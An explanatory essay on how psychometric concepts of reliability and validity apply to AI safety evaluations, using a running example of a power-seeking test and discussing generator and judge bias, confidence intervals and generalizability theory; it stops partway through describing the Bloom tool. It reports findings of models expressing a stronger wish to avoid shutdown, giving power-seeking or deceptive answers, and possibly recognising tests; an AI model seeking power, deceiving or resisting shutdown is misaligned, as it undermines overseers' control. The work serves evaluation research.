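# Consistency across test sets and validity in AI safety evaluation

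## Reliability, validity and the claim behind a safety score

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a test that developers, auditors or researchers run to find out whether the model has a property relevant to safety, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, to deceive its users or to seek power. The result is usually a number, from which the people who publish it usually want to draw a conclusion about the model, such as that it is honest. Psychologists have made the same kind of inference from tests of intelligence and personality for over a century. In psychometrics, the study of measurement by such tests, reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same subjects agree, and validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the property the testers had in mind.

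Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new language model seeks power, meaning that it tries to acquire access, resources or influence beyond what its task requires. The developer has another AI model write 300 questions, puts them to the new model, and finds power-seeking answers to 12 of them (4%). As a check, the developer has the same AI model write two more sets of 300 questions, and the new model gives power-seeking answers to 15 (5%) and 12 (4%) of them. The developer concludes that the new model rarely seeks power.

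### The parts of a safety evaluation

The generator writes the test items, which are individual questions or scenarios. Here the generator is an AI model following written instructions; elsewhere it is often a group of people. One item might describe an assistant that manages a company's servers and finds an administrator's password it does not need, then ask what the assistant does next. The target model, which is the model under evaluation, answers each item. A judge, again either an AI model or a person, labels each answer as power-seeking or not. The score is the share of answers labeled power-seeking. If the developer had chosen a different generator, judge or style of question, the same target model might have received a different score.

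There are two common ways to repeat such a test. A resampled test set is a new draw from an existing pool. For example, a developer with 3,000 questions might pick another 300. A regenerated test set contains new items produced from scratch by the same procedure, usually with the same AI model and instructions. Resampling guards against a lucky or unlucky draw from the pool, and regenerating also guards against an unusual first batch of items. Both methods normally keep the same generator, instructions and judge.

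None of this settles what the 4% measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which can be observed directly, from a construct, which cannot. For example, if a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately, that is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions (a criterion), but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert (a construct). The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. "The model gives power-seeking answers to about 4% of the questions this generator writes" stays close to the data, while "The model rarely seeks power" is a claim about a construct, the property the evaluation is meant to measure, and so needs more evidence.

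### Reliability and the true score

The developer who ran the test three times was careful by the standards of the field. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on AI benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban's 2026 survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety).

The usual mathematics for repeated measurement is classical test theory. Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, a doctoral dissertation, shows that nearly all of it follows from two definitions. A subject's true score $T$ is the average of the observed score $X$ over hypothetical repetitions of the test, and the error $E$ is whatever remains:

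$$X = T + E$$

The errors average out to zero, but only because of how psychometricians define $T$. No observation could refute it.

The psychometricians Lord and Novick explained the repeated measurements behind a true score with a thought experiment. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks again, repeating this many times. His true score is the proportion of favourable answers. Nobody can run this experiment on real people, because they remember, learn and get tired. It is almost possible with a language model, which has no memory of the previous question as long as the developer leaves the model unchanged and starts each conversation afresh. This removes a source of disagreement present in human testing, so close agreement is much less impressive in an AI evaluation than in a personality test.

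Reliability in the technical sense is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

The variance here is between subjects, so a test's reliability depends on the group tested. Suppose the true power-seeking rates of a group of models have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The variances are 4 and 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same test is given to near-identical models whose true rates have a standard deviation of half a point, the error stays the same but the reliability drops to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. As Borsboom points out, a single subject has no variance in true scores, so the coefficient is zero. The developer's 4%, 5% and 4% all come from one model, so they are not a reliability coefficient. They suggest that the error is small,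 but they don't indicate whether the test could tell a more power-seeking model from a less power-seeking one.

Testers can't observe true scores, so they estimate reliability indirectly. If two measurements have the same true scores and independent errors, their correlation across subjects equals the reliability, because they share only $T$. The main methods differ in where they get the second measurement.

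- **Test-retest.** The same subjects take the same items twice. With people there is no principled answer to how long one should wait, and Borsboom notes that the choice generally affects the result. With an unchanged AI model the wait is irrelevant, and what disagreement remains comes from randomness in the answers and in the judging.
- **Parallel forms.** The subjects take two different sets of items that the tester treats as interchangeable. Regenerated test sets belong here.
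- **Split-half.** The tester divides one set into two halves, correlates the scores on them, and corrects upwards because each half is shorter than the whole test. By the usual formula, $2r/(1+r)$, a correlation of 0.6 between halves becomes a reliability of 0.75. Measures of internal consistency, such as Cronbach's alpha, in effect average over all the possible splits.
- **Agreement between raters.** Two judges score the same answers.

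Parallel forms deserve some suspicion. Strictly, the forms must have equal means and equal variances, which psychologists have found very hard to achieve. A generator that produces two test sets from the same instructions may come close with no effort. But Borsboom objects that a true score belongs to the particular test that defines it, so equal true scores on two tests are at best an empirical fact and don't prove that the tests measure the same thing. If height and weight correlated perfectly in some population and had the same numerical values, one could estimate the reliability of a weighing scale with a tape measure.

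The word "true" is also misleading, because it suggests that the true score is the subject's real standing on the intended property. Borsboom counters this with a nonsense test. Its items are "I would like to be a military leader", an arithmetic problem and "I am over six feet tall", and the tester adds up the scores and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. Everybody has a true score on this test, even though it measures nothing of interest. The test is probably also highly reliable, since people's scores would differ far more from one another's than from their own on a second try.

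A patient's true score can also differ from the actual value of the property when the test measures the right property. Suppose that a diagnostic procedure detects Alzheimer's disease in 80% of the patients who have it and wrongly reports it in 30% of those who do not. If the disease is coded as 1 and its absence as 0, a patient with Alzheimer's has an actual value of 1 but a true score of 0.8, because the true score is the average result over repeated diagnoses. A healthy patient has an actual value of 0 and a true score of 0.3.

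In the developer's case, the true score is the rate the average would approach if the same generator kept writing sets and the same judge kept scoring them. The best guess is about 4.3%. Averaging over more sets would make that guess more precise by reducing noise, but it would not remove any bias that all the sets share.

### What validity is a property of

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, cites three reasons from Feldt and Brennan why researchers give much more attention to reliability than to validity: the theory of error is mathematically rigorous, reliability needs no data beyond the test itself, and validity requires subjective judgement. These reasons apply fairly strongly to AI evaluations, where another 300 questions may take minutes to produce.

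Psychometricians also disagree about what validity is. The modern discussion goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which deals with properties that have no accepted measure to check a test against. It places such a property in a "nomological network", a system of laws that connect the property to other properties and to things one can observe. The network yields predictions about the test scores, and the test gains support when the predictions come true. In the paper's illustration, a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Perhaps the test really measures academic ambition. But it also correlates 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class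 or career aims. That pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition an unlikely explanation. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, whether stable scores count for or against a test depends on whether the theory of the property predicts stability.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined the older kinds of validity into one. He treated validity as a property of what the scores mean and of the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. He listed six aspects: the content of the items, the processes by which subjects answer, the structure of the scoring, generalisation across tasks and groups, relations with other measures, and the social consequences of using the test. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) describes validity as a matter of degree, which new findings can raise or lower. He named two main threats. A test may be too narrow and miss part of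 the property (construct underrepresentation), or it may also measure something else (construct-irrelevant variance). He described this irrelevant variance as reliable, meaning that it can affect scores consistently. For example, a poor reader will lose marks on every version of a history exam written in difficult prose.

Kane agreed that validity concerns interpretations, but complained that testers got plenty of advice on how to collect evidence and little on which evidence to collect. He asked them to write out the inferences that lead from score to conclusion, which he called the interpretive argument, and then test its weakest assumptions. His example is an algebra test used to place students in calculus or a remedial course. Using the test this way makes sense only if the result does not depend on the day or the marker (generalisation), if it carries over to algebra outside a multiple-choice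 test (extrapolation), and if the remedial course helps those who take it. The developer must make similar inferences, from 900 answers to all questions of that kind, then to what the model does when it has real access to real systems, and then perhaps to a decision to release it. Agreement between regenerated sets is evidence about the first step.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that this whole tradition had lost sight of the simple question. On their account, a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test, and validation means finding out whether that fact is true. Borsboom could not see how a test could measure an attitude if attitudes did not exist. The same problem arises for AI. It is an open question whether a language model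 has any one disposition that "power-seeking" refers to, or whether its answers about passwords, budgets and shutdown come from unrelated habits, in which case there would be no such disposition for the 4% to measure.

Cronbach and Meehl partly answered this in advance. People began measuring temperature with only a vague notion that some things feel hotter than others, found that a column of mercury behaved more regularly than touch, and worked out the theory later. A rough concept may therefore be enough to start with. The causal account also has a practical weakness. Taken literally, it counts a test as valid even if the property affects the scores only slightly and reading skill accounts for the rest. Borsboom deliberately leaves the question of how well a test measures to other parts of psychometrics.

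Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, traces the disagreement to whether each side treats validity as a property of inferences from scores or of the instrument. Anyone judging a developer's claim needs the first usage, because the claim is an inference and can be supported to varying degrees. But the right question to ask about the evidence is whether the scores vary because the models differ in power-seeking or because of something else.

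### A ceiling without a floor

The two concepts do meet in one piece of arithmetic. Let $Y$ be any criterion that one would like the score to track, say how often deployed copies of each model take access they do not need. If the errors in the test are unrelated to $Y$, whatever correlation there is between $X$ and $Y$ must run through the true score, and

$$\rho_{XY} = \rho_{TY}\,\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

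where $\rho_{XY}$ is the correlation of the observed score with the criterion and $\rho_{TY}$ that of the true score. Since $\rho_{TY}$ cannot exceed 1, the score's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate at most 0.7 with anything, however well chosen its questions are. (The condition about errors matters. If one judge scores both the test and the criterion, the same mistakes can turn up in both and push the observed correlation above the limit.)

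Borsboom denies that this limits validity, and on his definition he is right, because a noisy test of a real property is imprecise but still valid. The limit on the correlation holds whether or not one accepts his definition.

Under the formula, a highly reliable test can still correlate weakly with behaviour in deployment. Suppose the true score correlates only 0.2 with that behaviour. At a reliability of 0.49, the observed correlation is 0.14. If the developer lengthens the test until its reliability reaches 0.98, the ceiling on the observed correlation rises to 0.99, but the observed correlation itself rises only to just under 0.2. If the true score has no relation to the behaviour, the correlation is zero at every level of reliability.

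Cronbach and Meehl warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity." Agreement among items is evidence for a test only if the theory of the property implies that they should agree. A developer who wanted closer agreement than 4%, 5% and 4% could narrow the generator's instructions until every question was a variation on the stray administrator's password. The rates would then vary little between sets, but the questions would cover much less of what people mean by seeking power.

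## Working out what agreement between test sets can show

In the running example, the developer's three test sets gave 4%, 5% and 4%. To work out what this agreement shows, one can first list every condition of the measurement that could have been different. Psychometricians call each such condition a facet. Here the facets include the items, the generator, the instructions the generator followed, the answer format (a written question, a multiple-choice question, or a task with working tools), the judge, the judge's scoring rules, and the definition of power-seeking behind all of these. One can then mark the facets that changed between test sets, which in this example were only the items.

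Agreement between test sets is evidence that the facets that vary between them have little effect on the score. It is no evidence about the facets that stay the same, because these can't cause disagreement, however badly they distort the result. If a developer writes that a finding "held across three independently generated test sets", "independently" describes only how the items were generated.

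### Six ways to repeat a test

The common ways of repeating a test form a rough ladder, on which each step changes more than the one before.

| Repetition | Items | Generator | Format and judge | Definition of the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | reused | same | same | same |
| Resampled test set | new draw from the pool | same | same | same |
| Regenerated test set | newly written | same | same | same |
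| New generator | newly written | new | same | same |
| New format and judge | newly written | new | new | same |
| Independently built test | newly written | new | new | new |

A rerun of the same items would rank below all of these, and sometimes it does not even reveal the randomness in the answers and the judging. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks that use AI judges, found that a server between the experiment and the judges had returned a stored copy of an earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeats. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

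In a **bootstrap**, the developer draws 300 answers at random from the 300 already collected, allowing repeats, and computes the score. The developer does this a few thousand times, and the spread of the scores shows how much the score depends on which items happened to be in the set. The spread contains no information about other items. For example, if none of the 300 collected answers is power-seeking, every bootstrap score is zero.

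A **resampled test set** can reveal an unlucky draw, but it can't reveal a defect of the whole pool. If nearly all 3,000 questions are about office software, nearly all the questions in every draw are too.

A **regenerated test set** also exposes differences between batches, such as when the generator happens to write forty versions of one scenario in a single run. It does not expose anything the generator does every time. In their paper on *ASSERT*, a system for auditing AI models, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) point out that situations the generator never writes cannot affect the score, and that it may over-represent the scenarios it constructs most easily.

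If a new generator produces the second test set, habits peculiar to the first generator show up as disagreement between the two sets. The comparison doesn't reveal habits that the generators share, or any slant in the instructions if both follow the same ones.

A **new format and judge** can reveal much more. In their own audit, Fogliato and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 simulated conversations, and an AI judge rated 82% of them free of deception. When the same judge rescored the same transcripts five times, the rate stayed between 81% and 83%. In three new rounds of conversations from the same scenarios, it was between 82% and 87%. When they changed only the judge, it ranged from 80% to 95%, a spread that the reruns alone gave no reason to expect.

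The strongest comparison is with an **independently built test**, for which another team writes its own definition of the property, items and scoring rules. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes this as a check on benchmarks, since the scores of two independently built ones should correlate strongly if they measure the same thing. Even if the scores do correlate, the two teams may share a mistaken assumption, and a model may recognise both tests as tests.

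A developer who changes the generator, the format and the judge at once and still gets about 4% has good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any of the three, unless errors happen to offset one another. If the new result is 15%, the developer learns that at least one of the changes matters but not which, and has to change one facet at a time to find out. Even when the disagreement clearly comes from the judge, it doesn't show which judge is right.

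### Property, shared bias and noise

A little algebra shows how bad a consistent test can be. Suppose the developer gives the test to a large group of models, since a correlation needs more than one. Write a model's score on the first test set as

$$X_1 = P + B + E_1$$

where $P$ is the model's actual level of power-seeking, $B$ is the shared generator bias and $E_1$ is noise peculiar to that set. The bias differs between models. Some models may have learnt to leave passwords alone while remaining quite willing to enlarge their own budgets, and if the generator writes mostly about passwords, those models will look better than they should on every set it writes. On a second set from the same generator, a model keeps its $P$ and its $B$ and gets new noise, $E_2$.

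Assume that the three parts are unrelated to one another, and that their variances across models are 0.2 for the property, 0.7 for the bias and 0.1 for the noise. These numbers are only illustrative, and they add up to 1 for convenience. The two sets have $P$ and $B$ in common, so their correlation is

$$\text{corr}(X_1, X_2) = \frac{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2} = \frac{0.2 + 0.7}{1} = 0.90$$

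whereas either set has only $P$ in common with the property itself:

$$\text{corr}(X_1, P) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_X} = \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$$

Differences in power-seeking account for only a fifth of the variance in these scores, even though most psychometricians would call their reliability of 0.90 excellent. Classical test theory cannot reveal this problem because it treats $P + B$ as a single quantity, the true score.

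Adding more test sets from the same generator hardly improves the correlation with the property. Averaging ten of them divides the noise variance by ten, which raises the reliability to 0.9/0.91, or 0.99. The correlation rises only to $\sqrt{0.2/0.91}$, or 0.47, and averaging a million sets would give the same value to two decimal places.

A second generator can help, depending on its biases. If it has as much bias and noise as the first, and the two biases correlate at $r$, the correlation between the two generators' test sets is

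$$\sigma_P^2 + r\,\sigma_B^2 = 0.2 + 0.7r$$

With independent biases, agreement falls from 0.90 to 0.20, and the developer knows that something is wrong. With biases that correlate at 0.8, agreement is 0.76, which looks reassuring. From these data, the developer can't distinguish this case from a much better test, in which the property accounts for 76% of the variance and the generators have no bias in common. The correlation between biases also determines how much using many generators helps. Averaging one test set from each of ten generators would raise the correlation with the property to 0.85 if their biases were independent, but only to about 0.51 if every pair of biases correlated at 0.8.

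There is some evidence that AI models share biases large enough to matter here. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of trained human raters, and combining the models, even by counting only unanimous votes, made the ratings a worse guide to how much the pupils learned. The models were judging lessons rather than writing test questions, but Hardy and Kim attribute much of the problem to common training data, which question generators from different companies are likely to share too.

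Even generators that have nothing else in common can share a bias that comparing their test sets won't reveal. Suppose every question is so obviously a trap that each model's power-seeking rate drops by 3 percentage points. Subtracting a constant changes neither the correlations between test sets nor the spread of the scores. If the developer's model would have scored 7%, 8% and 7% on less obvious questions, it now scores 4%, 5% and 4%, and the three results agree just as closely. A second generator will expose the shift if its questions are subtler, but not if they are equally obvious.

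### The interval around 4.3%

The developer's three sets contain 39 power-seeking answers to 900 questions, or 4.3%. The standard error of a proportion is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.043 \times 0.957}{900}} \approx 0.0068$$

and going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from about 3.0% to 5.7%. It is easy to read this as the range in which the model's tendency to seek power probably lies.

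Error bars of this sort were uncommon in AI evaluation when Miller (2024) argued for them in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions, and the interval is for the average score over that population. For the developer, the super-population is everything this generator would write from these instructions, so the interval accounts only for the choice of items from that generator. Fogliato and colleagues say of their own audit that a larger sample only narrows the uncertainty about the population that the audit's design produces. Conclusions about deployment need a separate argument connecting that population to deployment.

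Even for that limited purpose, the simple formula has needed some correction. Miller warned that related questions carry less information than unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times as large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed by simulation that the usual intervals are too narrow for small tests. With 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gives no harmful answers, a common result in safety testing, because the interval then has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among others. For 0 harmful answers out of 100, it runs from 0% to 3.7%, and for the developer's 39 out of 900, from 3.2% to 5.9%.

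The most recent correction concerns how many different sources the questions come from. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared sets of 100 school mathematics problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score between sets was 2.7 percentage points, and when they were ten variants each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed equally wide throughout, so that in the second case it contained the right answer only 51% of the time. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by

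$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of items per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between items from the same source. If the developer's 900 questions are really 90 situations in ten versions each, and $\rho$ is 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large and the interval runs from 1.8% to 6.9%.

When there are very few sources, this correction cannot be estimated from the test data. Qiu also drew sets of 40 programming tasks from a single software project and calculated intervals by resampling whole projects. These intervals almost never contained the right answer, because with only one project every resample was the same. The developer has the same problem, since all 900 questions come from one generator. Qiu's remedy is to estimate the variation between sources from earlier results or a pilot. For the developer, this would mean trying the test with some other generators.

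### Generalizability theory

The standard method for such a pilot is generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser introduced in 1963. It divides the variance of scores into components for the objects of measurement (here the target models), for each facet, and for their interactions, whereas classical test theory puts every kind of error into a single term. An interaction between models and generators, which is $B$ in the example above, means that some models do relatively well on one generator's questions and relatively badly on another's.

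The researcher has to decide whether each facet is random or fixed. A facet is random if the study's conditions stand in for a larger universe of conditions to which the conclusion should apply. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both writing tasks and raters as random because it aims to generalise beyond the ones it used. A facet is fixed if the conclusion concerns only the conditions used. This choice changes what counts as error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), on automated essay scoring, notes that if the two essay tasks are fixed, the variance from candidates doing better on one task than on the other becomes part of the universe score, this theory's counterpart of the true score.

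For the developer, the choice decides whether the coefficient is 0.90 or 0.20. If the generator is a fixed facet, the bias counts as true score, and a single test set has a coefficient of 0.90. If the conclusion is to hold for other generators that might have written the questions, the bias counts as error. With $n_g$ generators writing $n_k$ test sets each, the coefficient is then

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_B^2}{n_g} + \dfrac{\sigma_E^2}{n_g\,n_k}}$$

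which is 0.20 for one set from one generator. A developer who only ever repeats the test with the same generator is treating it as fixed, usually without having decided to.

Researchers can also use the formula to plan later tests. They first estimate the variance components in a G study, then use them in a D study (D for decision) to work out what design a later test would need. With the variances above, adding more sets from one generator cannot raise the coefficient above 0.22 (0.2/0.9), while using one set from each of 16 generators would raise it to 0.80. Real estimates tend to be much less precise, especially when a study includes few models or few conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reported a coefficient of 0.251 for a composite safety score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

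A facet with only one condition in the data has no variance component. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had one AI judge mark short science answers against checklists and calculated a common reliability coefficient of 0.5223 from its verdicts. Although 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong, the same calculation on error-free verdicts gave 0.5231. The coefficient mostly reflected the collection of answers, so it was not a measure of the judge's reliability.

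Anand's study applies the theory to benchmarks on which an AI judge gives each answer a mark from 0 to 5. It covers 42 systems (14 models in three configurations each), nine judges and about 350,000 judgments. When such a benchmark compares systems, the error variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_r}{n_j}\right)$$

with $s$ for systems, $i$ for items, $j$ for judges and $r$ for repeats. The term $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the system-by-judge interaction, meaning that a judge is kinder to some systems than other judges are. It is divided by the number of judges and not by the number of items. So if there is one judge and the number of items grows without limit, every other term vanishes and the coefficient approaches

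$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

For questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, Anand puts this ceiling at 0.600 when the universe includes all nine judges, and at 0.798 when it includes only the six current models. Both figures are below the conventional standard of 0.8, so adding items alone can't meet it. With 30 items, meeting the standard would take 25 judges in the first case and five in the second.

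The existence of a ceiling follows from algebra alone, but its height depends on the design. With the six current judges, the other three sets of questions had ceilings between 0.829 and 0.929, which is good enough for most purposes. Using MT-Bench's own marking instructions and reference answers raised its ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material. When the judges only had to say which of two answers was better, the ceiling rose to 0.986. These benchmarks measure the quality of answers rather than safety, so the numbers may not carry over to safety evaluation. The algebra still applies there, and it holds for a single generator as well as a single judge.

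A high coefficient in a study of this kind still measures only reliability. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) states that any bias shared by a whole panel of judges goes into the estimate of a model's mean score, where the analysis cannot detect it. Anand also compared AI judges with human experts on SummEval, a collection of graded text summaries. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose much less, from 0.596 to 0.710, and stopped rising well before the largest design.

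### The attenuation paradox

Dropping questions whose results don't match the rest usually raises a test's reliability, but it can make the test worse, as Cronbach and Meehl's warning about internal consistency implies. Jane Loevinger named this problem the attenuation paradox in 1954.

In the extreme case, all 300 questions are equally hard to resist and perfectly correlated, so a model that gives a power-seeking answer to one gives a power-seeking answer to all. Every model then scores either 0% or 100%, and one question gives the same result as all 300.

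Less extreme cases follow from the formula for the sum of $n$ items. If each item correlates $c$ with the behaviour one wants to predict, and each pair of items correlates $r$, the total score correlates with that behaviour at

$$\frac{n\,c}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\,r}}$$

Suppose a test has ten items with $c = 0.3$. If the items correlate 0.2 with one another, the total has a reliability of 0.71 and correlates 0.57 with the behaviour. If they correlate 0.6, the reliability rises to 0.94, but the correlation with the behaviour falls to 0.38. This is because items that agree less can each add different information instead of repeating the same information. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* describes this conflict between precise measurement, which calls for high correlations between items, and good prediction, which calls for low ones.

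It is less clear how often this does harm in practice. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, argued that the ordinary correlation coefficient was unsuitable for discussing the paradox. The paradox remained with a curvilinear coefficient but covered a smaller range of cases, and Lord thought people overestimated how often it arose in real aptitude tests. Those tests, however, measure fairly well-understood abilities. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* argues that psychologists still rely too heavily on internal consistency when choosing questionnaire items, and cites a review in which internal consistency was often the only evidence reported for a scale.

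Safety evaluations seem fairly vulnerable to the problem, because nobody knows how strongly the parts of a property like power-seeking correlate. If most questions are about passwords, the few about budgets or resisting shutdown will probably correlate least with the total score, so a rule that drops the least consistent items will remove them.

### What consistency is good for

Still, nobody should trust an inconsistent test. If the developer's three sets had given 1%, 14% and 4%, there would be no single score to interpret. Repeating the test also takes little work, so it makes sense to do it before any check that takes more.

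The best argument for a consistent but biased test is that bias may not matter when one compares models. For models A and B, the difference in scores is

$$X_A - X_B = (P_A - P_B) + (B_A - B_B) + (E_A - E_B)$$

Developers often want to compare two models, for example to find out whether a new model is worse than its predecessor. If the bias is the same for both models, it cancels in the difference between their scores, and repetition averages out the noise. Giving both models the same questions reduces the noise further, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores on individual questions vary equally and correlate at 0.5. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) provides some evidence that comparisons are more stable than scores, since changing the generator moved scores by 17.8 points on average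 but left the rankings largely intact.

The argument depends on $B_A = B_B$. Agreement between test sets from one generator cannot establish this, because an unequal bias would also repeat across them. In Fogliato and colleagues' audit, the GPT-5.5 judge rated 82% of GPT-5.5's conversations free of deception, compared with 64% for Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic. When Opus 4.7 judged the same transcripts, the figures were 80% and 97%, so GPT-5.5 went from an 18-point lead to a 17-point deficit. Anand found that the advantage of coming first was "not a constant that cancels" when judges chose between two answers. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often on average when their answer came first, but this advantage varied across systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

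Even a comparison between two versions of the same model can be misleading, although they have much in common. If the developer trained the later version on questions like those in the test, its score may fall because it has learnt how to answer them rather than because it has become less inclined to seek power.

The bias must also shift every model's score by the same number of percentage points. If a generator's obvious traps halve every model's rate, models that would have scored 8% and 4% score 4% and 2%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2. When a developer compares a single model with a fixed limit, such as a rule that allows release below 5%, the bias can't cancel out, because there is no second model that shares it.

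With the variances used earlier, comparing models is no better than scoring them one at a time, because the 0.7 already excludes any bias that all the models share. For two models picked at random, the difference in their scores correlates with the difference in their power-seeking at 0.45, the same as for single scores. Fogliato and colleagues suggest trusting a gap between two systems only if it is large compared with the shifts that other reasonable choices of judge, simulated user or scoring standard would produce. To check this, the developer has to rerun the test with some of those other choices.

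## Changing the model that writes the questions

One AI model wrote all three of the developer's test sets, following one set of instructions. Replacing that model is an easy check, because the target model, the judge and the scoring rules can stay the same.

A test set regenerated with the same language model is another sample from the same probability distribution over texts, so the generator's habits carry over. A preference for scenarios about office software is easy to spot, but other habits are less obvious. A generator may tend to write long questions full of helpful detail, or short, bare ones. It may word the power-seeking option so menacingly that any model would avoid it. Generators may also interpret the same instructions differently. If the instructions lack a precise definition of power-seeking, one generator may write about any request for extra permissions, and another only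 about resisting human control. Together, such habits make up the shared generator bias.

A generator's texts can share wording even when the prompt asks for variety. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models to write texts for a translation test, varying the topics, lengths and styles. In Bemba and Aymara, two languages with little training text, each model's texts shared more wording with its own texts on other topics than with the other models' texts. The English texts did not show this pattern, so wording alone may not identify the generator in English.

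### Human-written and model-written questions

Perez and colleagues introduced model-written evaluations in Anthropic's 2022 paper *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They generated 154 datasets. Crowdworkers rated the examples as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels, sometimes more than for comparable human-written datasets. Tests with the datasets showed that larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them, and that more training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

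Checks of this kind are done one question at a time, so a crowdworker can correctly confirm that each of 300 questions is about power-seeking without noticing that 200 of them describe the same sort of situation.

One part of the collection allows a comparison between whole sets of human-written and model-written questions. It contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 risks from advanced AI, roughly a third of them written by people. One power-seeking question asks whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without humans double-checking it. In 2024, researchers gave both kinds of question to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If both kinds measured the same property equally well, a model should score about the same on each. On average, the scores differed by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku, and the difference was statistically significant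 in 14 of the 16 categories. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave power-seeking answers to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

The 88% may be partly a clerical error. The auditors list inverted answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking among the bugs in the model-written questions, but they don't state whether they corrected them before calculating the rates. If they didn't, Haiku's real rate was 12%, and the gap was 13 points in the other direction. This error can't explain the average gap, because even without the 63-point difference, the largest in any category, the other 14 categories must differ by about 17 points on average for Haiku. The two kinds of question also differed in layout and number of options, as well as in who wrote them.

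The auditors then converted every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Using these numbers, a simple classifier could tell the human-written power-seeking questions from the model-written ones 99% of the time. The auditors themselves had a hard time telling the difference when they read single questions picked at random.

Next they had a newer model write fresh questions from the original definitions and examples. The gap shrank to 2–3 points, but only after they extracted the main topics of the human-written questions and told the newer model to write about those. One topic was the American presidency and ideas for improving the country.

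Some of that agreement arises because the new set was written to resemble the original. If the human writers favored questions about becoming president, the new set will contain many of them too, and the two sets will agree partly for that reason. The result does suggest that much of the original gap came from what the questions were about, but it is weak evidence that either set measures power-seeking. For an independent check, the second generator should receive the definition of the property and nothing taken from the first set.

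The auditors also did not treat the human-written questions as a gold standard. They had an AI judge, from a different company than the model that wrote questions, grade all the questions for quality from 1 to 10. The model-written questions averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. An AI judge may favour AI writing, but the auditors also found faults in both kinds when they read the questions themselves. They left the human topics out of their final version because the human-written questions did not cover everything worth testing. When two writers' question sets give different results, the difference shows that the choice of writer matters, but further work is needed to find out which set is more accurate.

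### Repeated suites and swapped models in Bloom

Developers can now automate the whole process. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool from Anthropic that turns a written description of a behaviour into a complete evaluation in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any example transcripts, and writes its own account of what the behaviour is and how it comes about. The later stages reuse this account.
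2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios, including the situation, the user and the tools that the target model will have.
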